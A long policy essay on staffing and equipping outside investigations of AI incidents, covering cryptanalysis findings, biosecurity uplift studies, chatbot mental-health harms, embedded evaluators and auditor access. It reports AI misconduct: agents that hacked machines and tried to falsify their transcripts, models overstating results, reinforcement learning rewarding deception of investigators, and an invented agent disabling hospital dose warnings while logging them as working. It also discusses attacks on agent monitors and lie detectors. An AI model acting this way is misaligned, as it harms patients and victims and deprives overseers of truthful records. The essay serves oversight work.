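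The team told university officials and several Canadian government bodies about the work before releasing it, left important details out of the paper, and is arranging for vetted researchers to apply for access to the code. Nicolas Papernot, who led the project, told the University of Toronto's news service that he wanted to understand the threat in an academic setting before criminals worked it out.

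The experiment has limits. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the researchers made their network vulnerable on purpose and did not try to make the worm stealthy. A well-defended company might have stopped it quickly. But the paper came out on 2 June, five weeks before OpenAI's agents began their attack, and it warned that AI agents could break into one machine after another without human direction. The Toronto team did the experiment with a small, free model and no help from a frontier developer.

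### What academics could start on the first day

Academic security researchers could begin some of this work within hours of an incident. If the model is commercially available, they could replay a published prompt and test whether a suspicious passage acts as an injected instruction. They could scan open-weight models and public datasets for the same trigger, in case the poisoned material reached more than one developer. They could also use an open-weight model to help smaller victims, who may have no forensic staff, read their logs. They would need the victim's permission for this but not the developer's.

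University researchers would need clearance to search a closed model's training data, run a scanner on its weights or read a company's internal logs. Clearance is needed partly to protect trade secrets and partly because the logs may contain working passwords, customers' files and evidence for a criminal case. Copying them carelessly could cause a second breach.

OpenAI's agents stored stolen material in public datasets on Hugging Face. A researcher who found and downloaded it could have saved evidence that was about to disappear, but would also have held other people's private data and working credentials. With public evidence like this, the safest course is to note the address and time, tell the victim at once and leave the copying to them, unless a lawyer has approved something else beforehand.

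## Judging the harm in medicine, biology, cryptography and other fields

Once investigators have a model's output, somebody has to judge whether it is correct, whether it could do damage, and how soon. A doctor, virologist or cryptographer can often do this from the output alone. Universities have such specialists in nearly every field, so academics start out better equipped for this task than for any other.

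Cryptographers had to judge possible harm quickly in late 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI tested what unreleased models could do against cryptography and the tests turned up new weaknesses. This was a capability shock, a sudden jump in what models can do, rather than a case of a model misbehaving. But it shows how quickly outside specialists can judge an alarming result, and what happens when they are not allowed to see it.

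### The lattice results

A large quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use. The replacements for that encryption, called post-quantum cryptography, mostly rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Two of the standards set by NIST, the US standards agency, use lattices: ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures.

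In a small version of the underlying puzzle, the secret is the pair of numbers 3 and 5, and the arithmetic wraps round at 17, like a clock with 17 hours. The sum 2 × 3 + 7 × 5 is 41, or 7 on this clock. The owner of the secret adds a small random error and publishes 8. Without the errors, anyone could work out the secret from two such equations using school algebra, but nobody knows a practical way to find it when there are errors and hundreds of unknowns. To save space and time, ML-KEM and ML-DSA use a structured version of the puzzle, in which most of the multipliers follow from a few others by a fixed rule, and an attacker might be able to exploit that structure.

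On 30 November Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model, one of which does exploit it. The attack needs a quantum computer, and for a fixed number of structured blocks its running time grows roughly as

time = 2^(c × (log₂ n)²)

where n is the size of each block and c is a constant. Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises (log₂ n)² from 64 to 81, so the exponent grows by about 27%. With the older attacks it roughly doubles. Making the blocks bigger therefore adds much less security against a quantum attacker than cryptographers had believed. But if c is enormous, the attack may still be useless against the sizes people actually use, and the formula gives no value for c.

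### Two weeks with the Cryptography Incident Review Group

A new panel of specialists, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), worked out how bad this was. Its 21 members serve in a personal capacity, and 19 of them list a university. They include Phong Nguyen and Alexander May, who specialise in attacks, and Chris Peikert and Vadim Lyubashevsky, who helped introduce the structured puzzle in 2010. Lyubashevsky, of IBM Research, also helped design both NIST standards. Few people could judge the results better, though some members had a professional stake in the answer.

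Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported that Steve Weis, an Anthropic employee, had announced the panel but called it independent of the company. At that point, its website did not explain how it chose what to review or whether it had any formal authority.

According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic gave several of the group's members the results on 16 November. The group published its assessment 14 days later, on the same day as the papers. The results were mathematical, so a cryptographer could study them without access to the model that found them. Anthropic also released proofs in Lean, but Martin (2026) noted in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that only AI models had so far compared the Lean statements with the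 papers.

The group concluded that the attack does not threaten the standards at present. It would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even their smallest versions. The smallest version of ML-KEM is meant to be about as hard to break as a cipher with 2¹²⁸ possible keys, so the attack is far worse than guessing. The group used AI models to improve the attack and estimate how many operations it needs. It expects others to improve the attack further, but does not know whether that will matter in practice. The speed-up comes as n grows, but the standards keep n fixed at 256 and add blocks to increase security.

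CIRG advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, at the highest security level they can manage, and to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics. It also asked the AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort went into each. A published attack is hard to interpret without that record. If a model fails to break a system after a month of work, that is some evidence that the system is secure, but outsiders can use it only if they hear about the failure.

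People outside the panel had less information. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote about the main paper hours before its release, when he knew its title and some of its claims but could not say how the algorithm worked. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) rightly said that it posed no imminent danger. But he expected the field to retreat to unstructured lattices, whereas the panel recommended staying with the current standards while preparing alternatives.

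Within a day of the papers' publication, an outsider had come to much the same view as the panel on 1 December. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, told people who already used the standards to do nothing for now, because a rushed change of keys was the bigger risk. He also expected the full consequences to take weeks or months to sort out. Two days later NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but urged organisations to switch to them faster.

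Cryptographers could be this quick because the standards are public and the field has agreed for decades on how to measure an attack. One drawback of the private review was two weeks of rumours, which Martin says included false claims that someone had broken RSA, one of the main encryption methods in use today. Aaronson saw no reason to hold the paper back once the rumours had started.

### Findings that academics cannot check

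The rumours that there was something else were partly right. On 2 December, US agencies revealed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and pose no immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

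| Finding | Is it correct? | Is it dangerous? | Is it urgent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme (July 2026) | Yes | It significantly weakens HAWK | No, because no live system was affected |
| Quantum attack on structured lattices (30 November) | Yes | Not at the sizes in use, though it may improve | No |
| Withheld weaknesses (5 December) | The companies and the US government say so | It affects some cryptography in use, to an unknown degree | They see no immediate threat, but both companies will switch their own systems by mid-2027 |

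The first row comes from Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University, who later joined the panel, published more than 2,000 words of comment on that work the day after it came out, in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026). No one can comment on the third row in similar detail without seeing the methods.

Specialists have had to guess from official wording instead. The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators to remove certain methods, and in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from them that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that one such curve was broken. The guess may well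 be right, but it leaves out the most important fact, which is how much work an attack now takes. The best published attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Cryptographers would call the curve broken if someone cut that to 2¹⁰⁰, which is still too many to carry out, or if a laptop could finish the attack in an afternoon.

Soghoian also notes that NIST's confidence seems to cover only the published lattice work. As he understands it, those who know more have had to promise secrecy, and he wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk. The government may instead be moving toward more secrecy. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, relays a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI cryptography research and that the NSA may require security clearances and the right to see findings first. At least five of the panel's 21 members list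 only employers outside the United States and would probably struggle to get clearance.

Short of publishing, the companies could let a few academics read the methods in confidence and state publicly how many steps each attack takes. They could also publish a hash of the withheld work, to prove later what they had and when. They would need to hash the whole text with some random characters added. Aaronson recounts that Charles Hoskinson, who had been briefed on the lattice results, posted a hash of the paper's title alone, and that somebody worked out the title by having AI models guess until a guess matched the hash.

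### Biology: would the answers have helped?

A correct answer about a dangerous virus may do no harm, because the person who asked could have found it in a library or may be unable to act on it. Biologists therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much more people achieve with a model than with the internet alone.

Between June and August 2025, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with AI models or with only the internet, on tasks that together imitate the process of building a virus from its genetic code. They registered the plan in advance and kept the investigators from knowing who was in which group. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the whole sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

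This is good evidence against a huge effect but weak evidence against a moderate one. So few people finished in either group that detecting a doubling of the completion rate would have taken more than 300 people in each. The AI group did somewhat better at most of the individual tasks. In cell culture, for instance, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

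Results from written tasks are much more worrying. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues gave novices difficult written problems relevant to biosecurity, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The team included staff of SecureBio, a non-profit that has also served as an embedded evaluator. In a 2025 trial for Anthropic, people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans made with Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards off, scored 63% on average, and those made with the internet alone scored 25%.

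These results are compatible because carrying out a protocol is a different skill from writing one. A biologist who reads a suspect's chat history after an incident should therefore ask which obstacle the model removed. Instructions for a laboratory step that most trained people fail are more alarming than a well-written summary of published papers. The answer also depends on the suspect's experience, since someone with years of laboratory work may need only the plan. Laboratory trials take months, and models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, so investigators can use these studies' methods but shouldn't rely on their conclusions, which are already out of date.

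### Mental health and medicine: who has the conversations?

When a chatbot reinforces someone's delusions, the harm may not be visible in any single message. Clinicians need the whole conversation, sometimes months of it, and they need to know how the person was doing before it began.

In a 2026 study, Jared Moore of Stanford and colleagues obtained such conversations directly from 19 users who reported psychological harm, many of them from a support group, so they didn't need any company's permission. They sorted 391,562 messages using 28 categories. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs, and did so much more often in longer conversations. However, users' copies don't usually include the system prompt or the company's safety flags, and the team had no comparable logs from people who came to no harm. The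 team could describe these conversations, but couldn't determine how often chatbots cause such harm or whether the illness began before the chatbot use.

The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard of Aarhus University in Denmark and his colleagues searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, most often by strengthening delusions. Unlike Moore's team, they knew how many patients they had searched. But they had only what staff had written down, and staff rarely ask about chatbots, so the true number could be much higher. Without transcripts, they also could not examine what the chatbots had written.

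AI companies can count warning signs across all their users. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 of its roughly 800 million weekly users. ChatGPT did not necessarily make any of them ill, since people with psychosis use chatbots too. An outside psychiatrist would want to follow those users over time and compare them with similar people who rarely use chatbots, which would require both OpenAI's logs and patients' medical records. A hospital could start on a small scale by asking patients to download their chat histories and let researchers link these to their medical records. The hospital would need ethical approval, which it would be better to get before an emergency.

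Doctors who check only a model's answers about physical illness can wrongly conclude that the model is safe. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and asked them to decide what was wrong and where to seek help. Given the scenarios directly, the AI models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used whatever they normally would. Users left out symptoms or missed the correct suggestion among several.

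### Reports from outside the companies

Most reporting rules ignore sources like the support group in Moore's study. New York's RAISE Act puts the duty to report on the developers of very large models. In October 2026, the social scientists Matias and Zhang argued in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that this leaves out much of what can go wrong. A developer that releases open weights cannot see what happens on other people's machines, and an agent's risk depends less on the cost of training it than on its tools, its freedom to act and where people use it. They want reporting to cover everyone involved in putting a model to use.

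In practice, that would bring in hospitals, schools and small businesses, which often notice harm before the developer does. Matias and Zhang also warn that the Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend cheaper ways to report, shared standards for describing an incident and its analysis, and strict rules on conflicts of interest. They add that reinforcement learning can reward models for misleading investigators, and that science has no reliable remedy yet. The agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to falsify their transcripts, so a victim's account is valuable in a way that the developer's own records are not.

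Such reports are a poor guide to how common a problem is. People who have been hurt are more likely to write in, newspaper stories prompt a rush of similar complaints, and some people will be mistaken about what caused their trouble. Drug regulators face the same difficulty. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme for reporting suspected side effects in 1964, after thalidomide, and regulators treat a cluster of cards as a reason to investigate, not as a measure of how common the side effect is. Few AI laboratories employ survey researchers or community organisers, who know how to collect reports from people who distrust companies and officials.

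### Why specialists need a model evaluator beside them

A specialist who is right about medicine or viruses can still be wrong about the model. Suppose a psychiatrist receives a screenshot in which a chatbot encourages a patient to stop taking medication. The user may have spent an hour setting up a story in which the chatbot played a villain, or a company may have told it in the system prompt never to disagree. The psychiatrist can say that the advice is dangerous, but cannot tell from the screenshot whether the chatbot is likely to give it to the next patient.

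Fluency also makes harm hard to judge, because models write wrong answers as confidently as right ones. Even experts can have trouble telling them apart outside their own narrow speciality. In 2025, SecureBio and its partners wrote a test of practical virology and gave expert virologists questions matched to their own areas. The virologists averaged 22% with internet access, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. One virologist's opinion of a transcript is therefore an unreliable basis for judging its harm. Clinicians also differ in their judgments, and when OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists rate its models' replies in difficult conversations, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

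Model evaluators, by contrast, know how to recover the full prompt, rerun it and count the results, but a high score on a biology test gave them little idea of what novices would manage in the lab. They can also recognize when somebody has used a model badly. In Zhang's study, models working alone often did better than novices using them, so a biologist who tries a few questions and gets poor answers may underestimate what a more skilled user could get from the model.

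The two can divide the work. In the psychiatrist's case, the evaluator would obtain the whole conversation and the system prompt, and rerun it 200 times on the same version of the model, with and without the villain story. The evaluator would then mix the replies with some from an older model and some written by clinicians, and remove the labels. Two psychiatrists would rate them separately for accuracy and danger, and a third would settle their disagreements. If they judged 30 of the 200 replies dangerous with the story and none without it, the company would know that the fault depends on role-play, and roughly how often role-play causes it. To estimate how many patients were at risk, the company would still have to count the users who have conversations like that.

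A pair like this could finish in a week or two if the company still offers the model and the patient agrees to share the conversation. The computing costs almost nothing, but the psychiatrists' time costs more. A university that wants them available at short notice has to arrange cover for their clinics beforehand.

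## Choosing the team and settling its access, budget and terms

An official who calls in outside investigators must negotiate their access before anyone knows what went wrong. Goyal and colleagues, of Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, tested how much each kind of resource helps an auditor. In simulated audits, they jointly varied how far into a model the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and the size of the detector, a small network the auditor trains to judge the results.

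In one task, the auditor estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The team trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the detector was reasonably large, and a larger detector cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Seeing more of the classifier's workings cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's answers. If a lender's model approves about half of each group, someone who just counts the answers for five applicants per group will typically be off by about 0.32. With 50 applicants per group, the error falls to about 0.10.

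Access mattered far more when the developer might cheat by replying to a query with the model's answer to a different one. Goyal and colleagues scored detectors by how often they rated a random dishonest answer more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors given only yes-or-no answers scored 0.50, however many queries they had. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, activity from the layer nearest the output added 0.06, and activity from the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. A developer can easily fake an answer but would have trouble faking the activity of every layer to match it.

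Lie detectors needed only limited access to a model to work well. The team used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Detectors trained on 3,000 transcripts without any of the model's internal activations scored 0.90. Adding the activations of one layer near the output raised the score to 0.98, and with that layer even 100 transcripts were enough to score 0.92. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. If a company refuses to hand over its weights, an official could instead ask for one layer's activations on the saved transcripts and, on a task like this, lose very little performance.

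These detectors were trained on the same kind of lie they were tested on. Their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds that were not in their training data. In one of these, a model under pressure chose a different answer from its usual one. The Llama and Mistral detectors with the most access and data scored 0.49 and 0.47 on that kind of lie, no better than guessing, and extra access made the results on it slightly worse. The lie in a real incident will probably be of a kind that no detector has been trained on.

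A crisis differs from these audits in several other ways. The classifiers in the first two tasks had fewer than 900 weights each. "Compute" meant the size of the detector, which never exceeded 200,000 parameters, not the computing needed to replay an agent's work or retrain a model. The researchers knew every right answer, had complete records and were in no hurry. They did not vary access to training data or logs, although the successful teams in Anthropic's auditing game had training data, and the Hugging Face investigators had little besides logs. So an official cannot use the numbers to decide how much access to demand. It is still useful in the negotiation to ask which resource a particular question needs and what could replace it.

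### Whom the companies let in

According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier companies committed in September 2026 to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had named six organisations between them.

| Company | Organisation | Work |
|---|---|---|
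| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessments, by six people |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Evaluation |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Testing models, their alignment and their safeguards |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight: six people for four months |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Watching and debugging training runs with interpretability tools |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
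| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests: six weeks |

None of them is a university. Faculty, which leads Accenture's part, is a company despite its name. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions early talks with several more organisations but names only Hugging Face.

Anthropic's first criterion is expertise in assessing frontier models, including knowledge of how evaluations go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. Evaluators should also be independent, which rules out holding shares in the company they assess. Many professors would meet the independence criterion more easily than the expertise one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that repeatable tests matter as well as access. Academics have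 more practice than most at running such tests.

METR had gained its access through smaller jobs. According to METR's list of its own publications, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. In the autumn, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses. A university group could offer to do a job of that size for a company, and after two or three such jobs it would be a much safer choice in an emergency.

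### What the evaluators may say

The terms have been changing quickly. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, the company could veto the whole review, though it removed nothing. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR may publish its conclusions without a veto under the arrangement announced in October. Anthropic can still require some redactions, and these can remove important evidence. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under terms that let Anthropic cut any non-public information and let METR disclose that cuts had been made. In a companion assessment published the same day, METR reported that Anthropic had cut most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

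OpenAI's terms are tighter, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes them in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, sees the models' unedited reasoning and will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI approves the individual staff and may request redactions. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research's team may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. He welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised. Transluce also writes that its access is not comparable.

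A team bound by Transluce's rule could have told the public almost nothing about the Hugging Face attack, because an unreleased model ran nearly all the agents. Under Apollo's rule, the team would have needed OpenAI to confirm an OpenAI researcher's remark that the company had trained agents to collaborate. Neither set of terms was written for an incident, and nobody should copy them into a contract for one.

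More than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations have signed a better starting point, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want companies to:

- use evaluators who keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings;
- admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them disagree in public;
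- limit redactions to a fixed period and to a few interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and let evaluators speak directly to the board;
- protect evaluators from lawsuits and loss of funding when their findings are unwelcome;
- give them the access that senior employees have when they do comparable work, except to sensitive customer data.

The signatories include professors from Berkeley, Princeton, Stanford, MIT and Cambridge, who all signed as individuals. They also want companies to open other routes for independent researchers, since embedding can serve only a few people.

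GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* identifies seven questions the two sides must settle. GovAI meant them for routine assessments, which it recommends running continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. This section adapts the questions to an incident and answers them.

| Design question | A reasonable answer after an incident |
|---|---|
| Scope | All suspected causes, including training, and earlier events that look similar |
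| Information gathering | The team chooses its own samples and can run the model that failed |
| Duration | One month, with a second if the cause lies in training |
| Timing | Records secured on the first day, the rest of the team within a week |
| Terms of engagement | Named staff, declared conflicts, no fee from the company |
| Disclosure | Redactions within 14 days, each with a published reason |
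| Escalation | A named regulator or judge decides disputes about access within two days |

Scope is the term most worth negotiating. A team can often get more transcripts later by showing how many are missing, as the Hugging Face investigators did, but a contract that excludes the model's training from the investigation prevents the team from investigating the root cause.

### Who pays the evaluators

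Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that most of the organisations behind the Forum's letter are independent in any sense the public would recognise. He traces the evaluators' funding to charities backed by billionaires who also invest in AI companies. Many of these charities are linked to effective altruism (a movement that tries to direct money to where it does most good). He also finds that people move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how anyone would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators depended on grants from a charity funded by oil money.

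Bak-Coleman's best argument uses METR's own test for conflicts of interest. METR's staff must ask whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if they published every detail of a conflict. He thinks the whole structure fails that test, whatever the individuals are like. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes a related complaint about social ties, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has.

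Bak-Coleman anticipates the reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable funds and that former employees have sold theirs. He is right that this leaves the structure in place. A stronger reply is that a map of connections does not show that anyone softened a finding. METR depends on donations, with about $71 million committed over six months according to its funding update, but it publishes unflattering conclusions about companies whose goodwill it needs. Evidence from medicine, however, favours the critics. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies sponsored by a drug's or device's manufacturer were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions. METR also acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with companies affected how it designed the exercise, for example by offering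 them a silent exit.

Direct payment is harder to defend. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture but concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies had also announced a partnership in December 2025 to help large firms adopt Claude, which included plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on it. That partnership looks like the "other significant commercial business" that the Forum's letter would rule out.

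For an incident team, the simplest remedy is for the government to pay the members and bill the company for the computing. A fixed levy on all developers would also work, as long as the company under investigation cannot choose who gets the money.

### Whether professors would be more independent

Tenured professors have an advantage over a small non-profit because no AI company controls their salaries, and they can lose a company's goodwill without losing their jobs. But professors have ties to companies too. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, examined AI faculty at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding could be traced had taken money from large technology companies. Other professors consult for companies, hold shares in them or hope to place students there. Bak-Coleman's map includes some academic centres, such as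 Georgetown's CSET, which funded the simulated audits by Goyal and colleagues. An official should therefore apply METR's test to everybody on the list, including professors.

Universities also expect to publish, and Cotra (2026) gives a good reason to want investigators who do. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of how AI systems escape control is too young to have settled methods for an auditor to apply, so outsiders need to see the evidence and not just a verdict. Professors gain little from the work if they cannot publish the evidence, and without it the public has little reason to trust the result.

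The same expectation can prevent a university from signing a contract. Stanford, for example, generally refuses research whose results it would have to keep secret. In the United States, much university research is exempt from export controls only because researchers are free to publish it and people of any nationality can take part. If a contract lets a company block publication, the project can lose that exemption, and with it the foreign students who do much of the work. A short delay for redactions is usually acceptable, so a university is far more likely to agree to the 14 days in the table above than to an open-ended veto.

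Some universities avoid the problem by running separate laboratories with permanent staff and security clearances. Johns Hopkins has its Applied Physics Laboratory, MIT has Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon has the Software Engineering Institute, which became home to the response team set up after the Morris worm. Their staff do not teach and can drop other work in an emergency. The laboratories depend heavily on government contracts, which makes them less independent of the state but leaves them fairly independent of AI companies. For work on secret material, an official should probably call one of these laboratories before an ordinary department.

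If an incident happens in October, most professors will be teaching, and a university that promises their time at short notice will have to pay someone to cover their lectures. Doctoral students have more time and often better technical skills, but they need results for a thesis, and a student who spends four months on material under a confidentiality agreement may have nothing to submit. Students are also badly placed to criticise a company that might hire them in a year. They should join as paid staff, with a written promise that they can publish the methods, and someone other than their supervisor should ask whether they want to take part.

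The team would also have to adjust to tighter security. METR (2026) lets only those working on an evaluation see an unreleased model's output, gives each such model an animal codename and keeps separate copies of its code for each job. Attackers still stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026. Few university departments work this way, and most would do better to use the company's laptops in its building than to promise to protect the material themselves.

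### How far AI can replace missing experts

AI agents can write the code for a probe or sort a million log entries, so a team now needs fewer engineers than it would have two years ago. It is less clear whether agents can also supply judgement, and two pieces of work from October 2026 give different impressions.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 choose experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. They compared it with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power, so it would need about 1,000 chip-hours where the best expert used 2,300. That efficiency has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. Academics with few chips need this kind of help.

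Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* gave models a harder problem, which was to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. An earlier study by Kirgis and colleagues, which *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) covers, had a similar result. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, and the researchers who had already worked on those questions rejected both results.

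Investigating an incident involves both kinds of work. Once a team has a list of suspects and a failure it can trigger, choosing the next replay resembles the tasks in *TasteVal*, and an agent may well do it better than a professor. Drawing up the list is closer to Epoch's problem, because the real cause may be something nobody has described before. Overstated findings also do more damage in an official report than in a research notebook. With AI assistance, a team can therefore manage with fewer programmers, but it needs at least as many people who can tell when a confidently worded analysis is wrong. AI assistance also does not supply what only the company's engineers know, such as which servers changed on which day.

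### What NASA's Toyota inquiry suggests about time

Even skilled outsiders can take months to investigate an unfamiliar system. In March 2010, after reports of Toyotas speeding up by themselves, the US road safety regulator asked NASA to find out whether the electronics were to blame, and hoped for an answer by late summer. NASA's engineers, who had long experience with spacecraft software, examined more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's code, tested circuits and exposed cars to electromagnetic interference. They reported in February 2011, after about ten months.

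NASA's engineers found no electronic fault that could have opened the throttle far enough to cause the dangerous accelerations, but they cautioned that failing to find a fault did not prove there wasn't one. The regulator blamed sticking pedals and floor mats.

The inquiry also had to rely on some information from Toyota. Michael Barr, a software expert working for crash victims, later studied the code with his own team for about 18 months. In 2013 he told an Oklahoma jury that faults in the software could make a driver lose control of the throttle. He also testified that the main processor's memory in the 2005 Camry could not correct its own errors, although Toyota had told NASA that it could. Toyota disputed his explanation of the crash, but the jury found against the company.

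The Toyota investigation took ten months, even though people had written the code in a language the investigators could read, and it didn't change while they read it. A month is therefore probably too short to fully explain a frontier model. The dispute over the memory also suggests that the contract should let the team test any factual statement on which its conclusions depend.

### A plan for one invented incident

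Suppose an AI agent manages the computer systems of 400 hospitals. Pharmacists at three of them discover that it has switched off the dose warnings in their prescribing software and recorded them as working. Two patients have been given too much of a blood thinner. The developer sells the model only as a service and does not share the weights, but is willing to cooperate. The health ministry has five technical staff, none of whom has investigated an agent.

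For the first month, the ministry could assemble 13 people.

| Role | People | Total days | Where to look | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead, used to reading agents' transcripts | 1 | 20 | Evaluation group or government institute | Everything the team sees |
| Forensic analysts | 2 | 40 | University group, with a security firm on call | Logs from hospitals and developer |
| Statistician and two graduate researchers | 3 | 60 | University | Transcripts without patients' names |
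| Serving engineer | 1 | 15 | University systems group | Deployment history and test servers |
| Training specialists | 2 | 40 | Groups that train large open models | Training tasks, scores and checkpoints |
| Interpretability researcher | 1 | 15 | University or non-profit | Activations, on the developer's machines |
| Pharmacist and doctor | 2 | 20 | University hospital | Prescriptions and patients' records |
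| Lawyer who also edits the report | 1 | 20 | Government | Contract and drafts |

Universities could fill most of these posts, but the lead should come from outside them. Very few academics have followed agents through transcripts this long, and a lead who misreads the transcripts will misdirect the rest of the team.

**On the first day**, protecting patients comes before finding the cause. Hospitals revoke the agent's permission to change prescribing software, and pharmacists check risky doses by hand. The ministry asks the other 397 hospitals to check whether their warnings are on. The forensic analysts copy the records that disappear fastest. The lead writes to the developer asking it to preserve the exact model, its system prompt and its training checkpoints, and to keep the model runnable by outsiders, which OpenAI did not do after the Hugging Face attack. The lawyer gets a two-page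 access agreement signed and leaves the details for later in the week.

**In the first week**, the statistician measures how complete the transcripts are by checking them against a random sample of changes in the hospitals' own logs. The two graduate researchers label what the agent did and check a share of the AI readers' work. The team replays the situation to see how often the agent repeats the failure. If the agent fails in 2% of runs, 150 replays have a 95% chance of showing the failure at least once. Testing ten variations, with different prompts, tools and servers, takes 1,500 replays. The pharmacist and the doctor list every patient who may have had a wrong dose, and report the list to the hospitals without waiting for the other work to finish.

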